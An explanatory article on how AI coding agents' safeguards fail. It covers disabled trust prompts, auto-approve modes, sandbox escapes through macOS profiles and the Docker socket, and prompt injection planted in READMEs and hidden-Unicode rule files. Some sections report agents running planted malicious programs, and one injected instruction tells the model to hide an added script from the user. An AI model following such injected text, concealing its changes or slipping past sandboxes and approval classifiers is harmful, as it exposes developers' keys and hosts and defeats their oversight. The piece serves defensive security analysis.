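# How security boundaries fail in AI coding tools: default settings, misread instructions and trusted configuration files

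## How coding agents are contained

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to complete a task that a user has described in ordinary language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and the code editor Cursor. The agent works on one project folder, called the workspace. On a developer's own machine, its commands run with the developer's permissions, so a careless or hijacked command can do anything the developer could do. The host is the part of the machine outside the agent's limits, including other files, stored keys and other programs.

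Vendors put four safeguards between the model and the host. Training gives the model some judgement about what not to do. An approval check is code that decides whether to run a proposed command, refuse it or ask the user. A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can read, write and reach over the network. The operating system or a container (an isolated environment with its own view of the disk) imposes these limits. A trust prompt asks users whether they trust a folder's contents when they open it.

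### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic calls the harness, supplies file access, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands), permission checks and the loop that lets the model take a series of actions. A turn begins when the harness sends the model its context window, meaning all the text the model can currently draw on. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness checks the request, carries it out if the check passes, and adds the result to the context. The model then chooses its next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the suite again. According to Anthropic,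 Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line.

The context window holds the user's requests alongside file contents, command output and any standing instructions in the project, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file. All of it reaches the model as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the user wrote. The model may therefore follow text in a file or web page as if the user had written it, which is called prompt injection. Engineers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by separating commands from data before the database interprets either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that language models have no equivalent separation, and that persistent attackers keep getting past the markers that developers put around untrusted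 text.

An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it comes across. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is also outside text and is meant to change what the agent does.

### The attacker

The attacker who matters for these tools can put text or files where an agent will read them, but has no login or physical access to the machine. This could be someone who publishes a repository (a project and its history, usually kept with the version-control program Git), files an issue, proposes a change to someone else's code in a pull request, or runs a web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses nearly the same threat model, in which the adversary influences web pages, documents, repository content or tool outputs, and doesn't need access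 to the model's internals or an earlier break-in to the trusted parts of the system.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series of findings from the company Pillar Security, lists READMEs, issues, dependencies, code comments, logs and web content among coding agents' routine inputs. The machine an agent runs on often holds source code, SSH keys (which give access to other servers), cloud tokens, logged-in browser sessions and the right to publish software packages. Publishing rights are the worst to lose, since a malicious package reaches everyone who installs it.

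How much this attacker can do is open to dispute. Google lowered its rating of one Antigravity finding in the Pillar series, reasoning that exploiting it takes social engineering or a user who trusts a repository with an injection in it. That reasoning is fair for a stranger's project downloaded on a whim, but much weaker for people who maintain open-source software. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (RCE stands for remote code execution) describes a maintainer who trusts a repository because it is their own and the tool will not work otherwise. Strangers begin sending pull requests some months later, when the maintainer has already trusted the repository without being tricked into it.

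### "Run the tests", layer by layer

Suppose the user wants to run the tests in a JavaScript project, where the usual command is `npm test`.

Coding tools ask the user to trust a folder before the user makes a request. Claude Code shows this prompt when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they have not yet trusted. Codex may stay read-only until the user trusts the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Microsoft's editor VS Code has a similar feature called Workspace Trust, whose Restricted Mode disables tasks and debugging. The user has only the folder's name and the question to base a decision on, but the decision also applies to files they have probably not read and files that do not exist yet.

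Trusting a repository can allow more than reading its files. Project configuration, meaning the settings files in the project folder that the agent, the editor or Git loads, can specify programs to start. A hook is a command in a settings file that runs automatically at a given event, such as the start of a session. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and a settings file often starts it. Datadog Security Labs showed in both Codex and Claude Code that a trusted repository could run its own code before the user typed a first prompt, without a model response or command approval.

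Once the user types the request, containment also depends on the model's judgement. The model has more information than any other layer, because it has the request, the conversation and any files it has opened. It may well notice an odd instruction in a README. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project's package file defines, and the model can tell what that script does only if it has read the script and the files it relies on.

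The model's judgement is also probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a monitor that correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, so an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it misses. Measured failure rates can be much lower. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), injected instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed. The figure was 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's full-access mode. However, the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, so the low figure doesn't measure how well attacks tuned to a current one would work.

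The tool call then goes to the approval check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the command string before the command runs, and in some modes a second model also evaluates the command. Commands on the allowlist run without a prompt, while those on the denylist are blocked. A developer who is tired of prompts can add `npm test` to the allowlist, and Anthropic gives this command as an example of one to trust. After that, the check approves `npm test` because the text matches, even if the script it runs has changed.

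If no rule settles whether an action is allowed, the outcome depends on the mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In an auto-approve mode, the agent acts without asking the user about each step. In one such mode, called auto mode, a separate model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans from version 2.1.283.

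In headless mode, a script runs the agent and no user is present to answer prompts. From version 2.1.302, a headless Claude Code run with no mode set denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it. But Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that the trust prompt never appears in headless runs, and the session continues as if someone had accepted it.

Asking a person to approve commands adds less protection than one might hope. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence. In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same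 commands (89%). A 13.6% refusal rate is poor for a safeguard, even with a generous allowance for two limitations of the experiment. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic published the comparison to justify making the classifier the default.

If the approval check passes `npm test`, the command starts running. A sandbox can act only from this point, based on what the command does rather than what its text looks like. The operating system blocks any file write or network connection outside the sandbox's limits, for the command and every process it starts. Anthropic notes that this holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

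Codex and Claude Code rely on different layers by default. Codex limits writes to the workspace and its temporary folders and blocks network access. In a version-controlled folder, it recommends a setting that would let the tests run without asking for approval. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it, so it relies mostly on the approval check.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole disk, including credential files. A hostile test script could therefore read an SSH key, and the network limit would have to stop the script from sending the key off the machine. Without file limits, Anthropic warns, a compromised agent could escape the sandbox and thereby gain network access.

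The operating system permits any write to an allowed folder, whether the file holds test results or instructions for another program. Vendors therefore protect particular paths inside the workspace that are known to hold such instructions. OpenAI keeps the `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a longer list that includes the `.vscode` folder, Git's hooks and the file that defines a project's MCP servers. If a protected settings file is a symbolic link (a file that stands for another file elsewhere on the disk), Claude Code's sandbox also protects the file it points to.

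Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. To isolate all of these, a developer has to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a separately installed sandbox.

### Pillar's three layers of the boundary

Cohen and colleagues argue that the real boundary around a coding agent has at least three layers. Direct execution is what the agent's own process can run. Workspace writes are the files that the agent can create or change. Host trust is what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. By contrast, the usual rule of thumb is that the agent may do anything inside the workspace and the rest of the machine is safe.

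The test suite runs under the sandbox's limits and writes a cache and a report to the project folder, as those limits allow. Afterwards, the editor's Git integration scans the folder, and a task runner may load the project's task definitions from it. Those programs run on the host with the developer's permissions, and they generally do not distinguish files the developer wrote from files the agent wrote. A hostile test suite, or an agent influenced by an injected instruction, could therefore use only permitted writes to leave a file that one of those programs will execute.

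Background services pose the same problem without involving a file. Docker Desktop, a program for running containers, accepts requests through a local connection. An agent that can reach this connection can use Docker to do things the sandbox forbids the agent from doing itself. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to Docker's connection effectively amounts to access to the host.

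Pillar sells a product that monitors such handoffs, so it has a commercial reason to stress host trust, but the vendors' responses suggest that the problem is real. The series describes seven ways to cross the boundary, found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar lists five as fixed, one of which has a CVE (the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability). Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating.

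Project files have controlled what machines build and launch for decades, and malicious repositories could abuse that long before coding agents existed. Agents add a new risk because a trust prompt covers a folder only as it is when the user opens it. The agent keeps writing files after the user has answered, and a host program may use one before anyone has looked at it.

A boundary built like this can fail without anyone breaking it by force. In failures of defaults, a layer is absent because the product ships with it switched off or the chosen mode skips it. In failures of misreading, the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction, or the approval check interprets a command differently from how the shell will run it. In failures of trusted configuration, a program outside the sandbox runs a settings file that came with the repository or that the agent wrote, because it normally runs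 such files.

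## Default settings that leave a boundary off

Few users change a program's default settings, so the vendor's choices largely determine how much protection people get. A default can leave a boundary off in three ways. The vendor may ship a protection switched off, as Cursor does with its trust prompt. A mode may approve every command the agent proposes. Or a sandbox may be running but permit any operation its developers did not think to forbid.

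### Cursor's missing trust prompt

Cursor, like VS Code, uses a task file in the project's `.vscode` folder that lists commands for jobs such as building or testing the software. The file can set a task to start as soon as someone opens the folder. In VS Code, Workspace Trust blocks these automatic tasks until the user says that they trust the folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* reported in September 2025 that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust off, so the tasks could start without that approval.

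An attacker publishes a repository whose task file contains a malicious command set to run when the folder is opened. When a developer downloads the repository and opens the folder in Cursor, perhaps only to look at the code, Cursor runs the command with the developer's permissions, without asking first. The command can then steal stored keys, change files or contact the attacker's server. If the stolen keys belong to automated accounts, which often have broad permissions, the attacker can use them to get into the company's build systems and cloud services.

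The editor starts the command without involving the language model, so the command never goes through the agent's approval check. The developer has not asked the agent for anything.

With VS Code's default settings, the same task would wait until the user answered a prompt asking whether to trust the project. Oasis Security puts VS Code users at "lower risk", which is about right, since a developer who clicks "trust" lets the task run there too. The prompt is the only difference between the two editors here, and it matters most to people who open a stranger's project just to read it, because they can refuse and still read the code.

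Others had objected before Oasis. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* showed that a project setting could make the editor run a program when the user merely viewed a PHP file. Imperva then found that someone had raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023. The maintainer had replied that Workspace Trust was off by default in Cursor and that users could turn it on.

Cursor gave Oasis much the same answer, explaining that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). An October 2025 copy of Cursor's *Agent Security* page says that restricted mode breaks the features people typically use Cursor for. It recommends a basic text editor for repositories that the user does not trust.

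This argument has some merit. VS Code is still a decent editor without tasks and debugging, but most people install Cursor for its AI features. If answering "no" turns those features off, most users will probably learn to answer "yes" without thinking. The advice to use a text editor is weaker, because it relies on developers remembering to decide whether they trust a repository before they open it. Workspace Trust would have prompted them to make that same decision.

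Cursor could also have shipped with a narrower protection turned on. Oasis suggests that teams consider a separate setting that stops tasks from starting automatically. As a default, it would presumably have blocked the attack Oasis described without affecting the AI features. It would not have stopped Imperva's attack, which didn't use a task.

Cursor promised updated security guidance, but the default has apparently stayed the same. A September 2026 copy of its documentation still describes Workspace Trust as "disabled by default". Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, in a copy from November 2026, tells company administrators to enforce Workspace Trust through their device-management software, which would hardly be necessary if it were already on. The guide recommends restricted mode for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos". Oasis names no affected version because the exposure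 comes from the default configuration, so anyone who has not changed the setting should assume they are exposed.

### Modes that approve everything

An approval check offers no protection in a mode that allows every command. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compares what approval checks allow with what the shell then does. Li tested three permissive modes in November 2026 and reported them separately from cases in which a check failed to enforce its own rules.

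In each trial, a model operating the unmodified product received a prompt to run a particular command. Li then checked for the command's intended effect, such as an altered file. The effect occurred in all 13 trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and in 10 of 13 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Product and mode | What the mode permits by documented default | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
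| Continue CLI 1.5.47, headless mode | Shell commands, without approval | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cline CLI 3.0.74, Act mode | Shell commands, with no allowlist to limit them | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Codex CLI 0.171.0, workspace-write mode | Ordinary writes inside the workspace | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the three trials without an effect, DeepSeek's model declined to call the shell. The products stopped none of the 26 attempts, though they could enforce a rule when they had one. Continue, for example, blocked `sudo`, the command for running something as administrator, after Li added it to the denylist.

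In these modes, once the model had accepted an instruction, nothing else in the product stopped the test command. Li prompted the models directly, so these figures don't estimate how often a prompt injection would succeed.

Most of this is expected behaviour, according to the vendors' documentation. Continue's headless mode allows the shell tool outright, and Cline's Act mode does not restrict the agent to a list of commands. A vendor can fairly say that the user chose the mode and that it worked as described, but that is less reassuring to a user who copied a headless command from a tutorial without reading the description.

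In Codex, by contrast, the sandbox stayed on. The documented permission covers ordinary writes inside the workspace, and the sandbox enforced that limit. When Li tested the sandbox by itself in this mode, it protected all eight targets inside Git's own folder and blocked writes outside the workspace across 968 attack commands.

An agent can still do plenty of damage inside the workspace. Li's test operations for Codex included deleting the source folder and rewriting the project's package file. Git can restore work that the developer has committed, but not changes made since. Codex's classifier, which is supposed to flag dangerous commands, classified 27 of 28 commands that altered the workspace as safe. Li counts this as a defect, even though the writes themselves are permitted. The disagreement is over whether permission to edit a folder includes permission to delete its contents without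 asking, and most developers would probably say it doesn't.

DeepSeek's three refusals show how much these modes leave to the model. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* found that an early version of Antigravity explicitly let the model decide, by default, whether a terminal command was safe to run without asking the user. Many models refused to fetch and run a script from the internet, according to the article, but such refusals are "suggestions, and not a security boundary". Li's results are consistent with this, since the two models received the same commands and only one of them ever refused.

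In headless mode there is nobody to ask, so the vendor must choose whether the program refuses the action or goes ahead. Continue goes ahead, as does OpenCode 2.3.0, another agent in Li's study, which turns every "ask" into "allow" in headless mode. Claude Code now refuses by default, so refusing is also workable. Continue's maintainers had archived the project before Li submitted the findings, so its default is unlikely to change. Li sent private reports to Cline, OpenCode and OpenAI on 22 November 2026, with a 90-day window before full disclosure.

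### Antigravity's allow-by-default sandbox

Every sandbox needs a rule for operations that its developers did not list. A deny-by-default sandbox refuses them, while an allow-by-default sandbox lets them through. The two designs can look alike at release, when the developers have covered everything they can think of. If the developers forgot something, a deny-by-default sandbox stops a legitimate program from working and someone complains, but in an allow-by-default sandbox everything keeps working, so nobody notices the gap until an attacker finds it.

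On macOS, coding agents usually rely on Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing engine. The vendor writes a profile, a list of rules that can only take permissions away, and Seatbelt applies it to a process at startup. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, examined Antigravity build 1.15.8 and found that its profile allowed everything by default and then blocked particular operations. Some operating-system features remained reachable, and a command could use them to start a program outside the sandbox. That program could write to the user's home folder and use the network, both of which the profile was meant to prevent.

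Lisichkin thinks developers choose the allow-by-default style because it is easy to maintain and rarely makes the application crash. Writing a deny-by-default profile can mean a week of tracking down hangs, each caused by a system service that the profile does not allow. He does not accept this as an excuse, and argues that adding prohibitions to an allow-by-default profile will never cover everything macOS can do.

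The attack does not work with Antigravity's default settings, which have Secure Mode on. It needs Secure Mode off, the terminal sandbox on and command execution set to "Always Proceed". Lisichkin's *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (2026) describes Secure Mode as the product's most restrictive configuration, which is supposed to limit network access, prevent writes outside the workspace and keep all commands in the sandbox. Google chose a cautious default for the product but a permissive one for the sandbox underneath it. A separate Pillar finding about a task file showed that even Secure Mode had gaps.

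Lisichkin replies that people pick "Always Proceed" when they tire of clicking "approve", and that they feel safe doing so because the sandbox is on. He doesn't give figures for how many users run this combination, but his reasoning is plausible. A sandbox is most useful to people who have stopped checking each command, and those are the users this profile failed to protect.

He also makes the broader claim that any sandbox sharing the operating system's kernel (its core) with the host is the wrong design and can be escaped with enough effort. One badly written profile is weak evidence for that. He says the deny-by-default profiles in other products blocked this route.

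Google downgraded this finding and did not patch it, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which relies on a Neowin report.

### The Docker socket

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all use deny-by-default profiles on macOS. Lisichkin (2026) reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* that an agent could get around all three through Docker Desktop, using nearly the same steps.

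Docker's background program, called a daemon, receives instructions over a local connection called a socket. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that access to this socket is powerful because the daemon runs as root, the account with full control of the system, and will share any folder on the host with a container on request. Docker's documentation therefore says that only trusted users should control the daemon.

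In Lisichkin's tests, the agent could run Docker's command-line program and reach the Docker socket. It then started a container with high privileges and used it to gain read and write access to the user's home folder. The sandbox blocked the agent from writing there directly, but Docker was now making the writes. The deny-by-default rules worked as designed but left the host open, because the developers had allowed the connection to Docker without accounting for what Docker could do.

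The attack required network access, which Lisichkin had turned on in both Cursor and Codex. macOS treats a connection to the Docker socket as a network operation, so the agent could not reach Docker with network access off. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* announcement says that sandboxed commands have no network access unless the user enables it, and Codex also blocks the network by default.

The vendors reacted in three different ways. Cursor rated the problem high in severity and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting Cursor on macOS before version 3.0.0, with a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. Its list of conditions differs slightly from Lisichkin's. It includes Docker Desktop and a further tool, the Dev Containers CLI, but does not mention the network setting.

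OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It argued that the problem depends on configuration. In the current permissions model, OpenAI said, a network proxy denies access to sockets like Docker's unless the active profile explicitly allows them. This seems inconsistent with Lisichkin's test, in which he describes turning on network access but no separate permission for the socket. OpenAI may have tightened the model after the test. Lisichkin does not say which version of Codex he tested.

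The Gemini CLI team said it was not a bug, because the documentation already describes the risk. Lisichkin reports no fix for Gemini CLI and names no version.

Lisichkin's post is the best source on how the vendors responded, because he sent the reports and describes each reply separately. He says only Cursor shipped a fix in response. Several other accounts suggest that more was fixed. The overview by Cohen and colleagues marks the Docker problem as "fixed" for all three products, but the advisory it cites is Cursor's. Techzine also reports the issue as resolved. The Next Web says three vendors have patched, but it counts only three in total, including Google, which it says did not act on the Antigravity findings.

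OpenAI is right that a user must change a setting before any of this can happen. But a developer who turns on network access probably wants the agent to download a package or read some documentation, and few would guess that the setting might also expose their home folder. A warning deep in the documentation does little to help them.

AkitaOnRails faced the same decision with AI-Jail, a small sandboxing tool, and made Docker access opt-in with an explicit warning. Users who need Docker can still enable it, and they learn what they are granting when they do.

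### How much stricter defaults would cost

Vendors say that stricter defaults would make their tools unusable. Their argument is strongest when the stricter default means asking the user to approve more commands. Li gave seven products' approval checks the same read-only policy and tested them on 161 harmless commands. Codex's check would have interrupted the user for 37 of them (23%), and the check in Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, would have done so for 28 (17%). Four other products interrupted for fewer than 4%. But those four let through between 12 and 53 of 316 commands that did more than read, compared with 2 each for Codex and Mistral Vibe.

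An interruption for every fifth harmless command would tire anyone, and tired users switch to modes that never ask. A Cursor user raises a similar complaint in a forum thread called *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*. The user objects that Cursor's sandbox mode runs any command inside the workspace, but also says that asking people to approve every command is no solution, "because that's not agentic at all", and wants a working allowlist. Sandboxes are another solution because they limit the damage without requiring approval each time, but this makes the rules inside the sandbox more important.

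The usability argument mostly fails for those rules. A strict sandbox profile is tedious to write, but the vendor does most of that work, and only once. OpenAI, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI team had all done it for macOS when Lisichkin tested their products, so Google can hardly claim that it is impractical for Antigravity.

Trust prompts annoy people, but asking once per folder is far less of a burden than asking once per command. Cursor's command-line agent, unlike its editor, asks about trust when someone starts it interactively in a new folder, so Cursor evidently considers the prompt tolerable in that product. In the thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works across many folders asks for a way to skip it.

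Cursor's main objection is that restricted mode breaks the AI features. That is true of its current restricted mode, but other companies have built theirs differently. IBM's *Workspace trust* documentation describes a "restricted safe mode" in which its coding tool, Bob, keeps working in an untrusted folder. Bob ignores the project's settings, which a stranger could have rigged, and does not connect to the MCP servers that the project configures. It also asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else. Snowflake took the stricter approach that Cursor seems to have in mind. In CoCo Desktop, according to Snowflake, a trust prompt replaces the chat window and the agent stays off until the user accepts.

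A vendor can change its defaults after release, as the code editor Zed did. According to Zed (2025), version 0.218.2 introduced a trust check on 17 December 2025. A new project now opens in a restricted mode, in which Zed does not apply the project's own settings or start the language servers and MCP servers that those settings name. Users can turn off this mode for every project with a single setting. Cursor could also turn its protection on by default and let users who understand the risk easily turn it off.

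## Project text that the agent takes as instructions

Even with every protection switched on, a coding agent has to read text that strangers may have written, such as READMEs and code comments, and this text enters the same context as the user's request. The harness can label each piece, but the labels are also text, so the model still has to judge whether each sentence in a README is a description of the project or an instruction to the model.

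An agent is sometimes right to follow instructions in a project file. For example, a user who asks an agent to build a project usually wants it to follow the build steps in the README. The user then gives some control over the agent to whoever wrote the README, often without knowing who that was.

### Standing instruction files

Vendors design their agents to follow instructions in certain files. Claude Code has CLAUDE.md, Codex has AGENTS.md, and Cursor loads rule files from a folder in the project. Developers use these files for coding standards, build commands and notes on how the project fits together. An agent should treat everything else in the project, such as READMEs, code comments and logs, as information rather than instructions.

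This difference comes from how the harness delivers the files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads the main CLAUDE.md files when a session starts and passes them to the model as a user message, right after the system prompt (the vendor's own standing instructions). A file that came with a repository therefore arrives in the same form as something the user typed. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md later, when the agent reads other files there, so a third-party library copied into a project could bring its own instructions.

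OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* suggests using AGENTS.md to tell Codex what to flag when it reviews code. For example, a team can tell it to treat typos in documentation as a high priority. Anyone who can change the file could presumably also use it to keep Codex from flagging a real problem.

These files influence the model but don't guarantee what it does. Anthropic says Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. If a developer writes "never run scripts from this folder" in CLAUDE.md, the agent may not obey it every time. An attacker who adds an instruction to run those scripts succeeds if the agent follows it even once.

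### The Rules File Backdoor

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an early attack that uses rule files. Pillar Security named it the "Rules File Backdoor". The attacker writes a rule file that looks like harmless coding advice and adds instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen. A person who checks the file sees only the advice, but the model also receives the hidden instructions.

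Pillar's researchers put such a file in a project and asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent produced a page that loaded a script from an attacker's site. In the file's hidden text, the researchers had described the script as a security requirement and told the model not to mention it, and the agent's reply left it out. The researchers demonstrated the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

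A poisoned rule file affects every later session by anyone on the team and often survives when someone copies the repository. Developers also share rule files through community sites. At the time, GitHub's pull request review screen did not show the hidden characters either.

Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, and kept to that answer after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub said users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. It is fair to expect users to review the output, because a careful reader could have caught the script added to the page, but it is much less fair to expect them to review an instruction they cannot see.

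GitHub later added a warning, shown on its website since 1 May 2025, for files that contain hidden Unicode text. It helps people who review files on the site, but not someone who copies a rule file from elsewhere and opens it in an editor. Karliner lists no fix from Cursor and names no affected versions for either product.

Pillar's demonstration ended with bad code in a file, which a developer might still notice before running it. By 2026, researchers were using text planted in plain view to make an agent run a malicious program itself.

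### The AI Now demonstration

On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, published an attack called "Friendly Fire". It targets people who ask a coding agent to check someone else's code for security problems.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a disguised malicious program. They edited the README to recommend a script as a routine security check, and that script started the program. They avoided giving the agent an overt order because they expected existing safeguards to flag it. Then they asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder.

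The researchers used standard Linux installations of both tools, without added hooks, MCP servers or custom settings files. They ran Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in a similar mode called auto-review. They tested Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5.

The attack worked with all four models, and the agent ran the program without asking for approval. The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and did not change it for the other three. When they asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy's source code contained any prompt injections, neither model found them.

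The most troubling runs are those in which the model noticed a good reason to stop but ran the program anyway. In some, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official geopy. In others, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match the source code supplied with it.

AI Now says it repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", but doesn't say how many attempts it made or how many failed. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The researchers stopped once the program had started and did not try to gain further access.

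The attacker has to get files into a library that the victim will check. A hostile maintainer could do this, as could someone who takes over a popular package. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, had already planted an instruction telling agents to delete its tests and code, though Claude Code caught it. AI Now also describes companies that update their dependencies automatically. If such a company has an agent vet each update, the vetting would trigger the attack, perhaps with no developer watching.

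AI Now told both vendors about the attack, although it falls outside their disclosure policies. Neither vendor had answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* appeared. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that there was no patch to wait for and no known use of the attack outside the lab. It also cautioned that AI Now tested only the listed versions, so newer ones may also be vulnerable.

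Both modes were optional at the time. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code, so many users now meet that condition without changing a setting. AI Now's tests predate the change, so they don't show how the current version would behave.

### Why a second model may not catch it

A model that judges commands needs information about what the agent is doing, and much of it comes from the project. Claude Code and Codex handle that information differently, but both approaches are vulnerable.

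Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out file contents so that a hostile file cannot influence the classifier as well as the agent. In its example, a file instructs the agent to send secret keys to a web address. The classifier can block this without reading the file, because sending keys to an outside address is suspicious whatever prompted it.

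The AI Now attack gives the classifier far fewer grounds for blocking the agent, because the user has asked for security testing and the agent proposes to run what looks like a security script. The classifier can't detect that the idea came from the README. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier loses this kind of information about sources, and accepts the loss in exchange for resistance to injections. If the agent writes a script itself, the classifier can examine the text in the tool call, but it would not normally receive the text of a script that came with the library.

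Anthropic's default rules tell the classifier to block code cloned from outside repositories, but they also treat the repository the user is working in as trusted. Both rules can apply to a downloaded library if the user is working in it. This explanation of why the classifier failed is inferred from Anthropic's design, because AI Now reports only the outcome.

Anthropic has a separate model scan file contents before they reach the agent. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scanner adds a warning. But many legitimate READMEs recommend running a script, so the scanner may have had little to detect.

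According to the third-party guide claudefa.st, the classifier also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md so that it can take project instructions into account. If so, a hostile CLAUDE.md could mislead both the agent and the classifier. AI Now says that variations of its attack using CLAUDE.md, or the equivalent file for Codex, also succeeded, and it suspects that agents treat these files more leniently.

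Codex gives its reviewer more text to read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the reviewer's transcript typically includes relevant tool outputs, which can include the text of a README. This makes it easier for the reviewer to trace where a suggestion came from, but the same text can mislead it. OpenAI wants the reviewer to block untrusted code, as well as instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's own. If the user has asked for security testing, a README's suggestion to run a security check hardly conflicts with that request, so the rule about conflicting instructions may not block it.

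Codex's reviewer considers only actions that need approval, such as those that would cross the sandbox's limits, so Codex can start a script inside the sandbox without review. AI Now says its program ran on the host, but doesn't say whether the reviewer approved a step outside the sandbox or the program ran inside it unreviewed. If it ran inside, Codex's default limits on writing and network access would have applied. The Hacker News reports that no sandbox was in the way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that auto-review leaves the sandbox in place. The result for Claude Code is clearer, because its sandbox is off by default.

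OpenAI itself warns that auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

### ParseGap's README trials

Li tested the same weakness on a small scale and, unlike AI Now, counted the attempts. In most of the live trials in *ParseGap*, Li put the command in the user's prompt, but in one set Li planted the instruction in a README. The trials used OpenCode and another coding agent, Roo Code, in command-line versions 2.3.0 and 0.1.17.

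With GPT-5.6 Luna, the planted instruction worked in all 4 trials on OpenCode and all 5 on Roo Code. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it worked in 2 of 4 trials on OpenCode and 1 of 5 on Roo Code. The effect did not appear in any of the three control runs for each pairing of product and model, so a fault in the test setup is unlikely to explain the results.

These trials show that text in a README can lead an unmodified product to carry out an attacker's command, and that the result with OpenAI's model was not a one-off. There were far too few trials to estimate a success rate. At the 95% confidence level, 5 successes in 5 attempts are consistent with any true rate above about 48%, and 1 in 5 is consistent with anything from under 1% to about 72%, so the last result does not establish a 20% risk.

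The evidence for a difference between the models is somewhat stronger. Across both products, the instruction worked 9 times out of 9 with OpenAI's model and 3 times out of 9 with DeepSeek's. If the two models were equally easy to mislead, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful because they used the same products and may have used similar wording.

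Li's tests don't establish whether the models are less likely to follow instructions from a README than from the user. OpenAI's model had the same perfect score whether the commands were in the README or the prompt. DeepSeek's model on Roo Code dropped from 4 of 5 to 1 of 5 when the instruction moved from the prompt to the README, but on OpenCode it scored 2 of 4 both ways. With so few trials, the drop on Roo Code could easily be chance.

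### Whether a better model would solve the problem

AI Now believes that vendors cannot fix this flaw in the model. One unchanged attack succeeded against four models from two companies, which is decent evidence that the weakness is widespread. Newer models may also have it. Willison (2026) relays a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that a different attack on auto mode, tested with Claude Opus 5, works 80% of the time.

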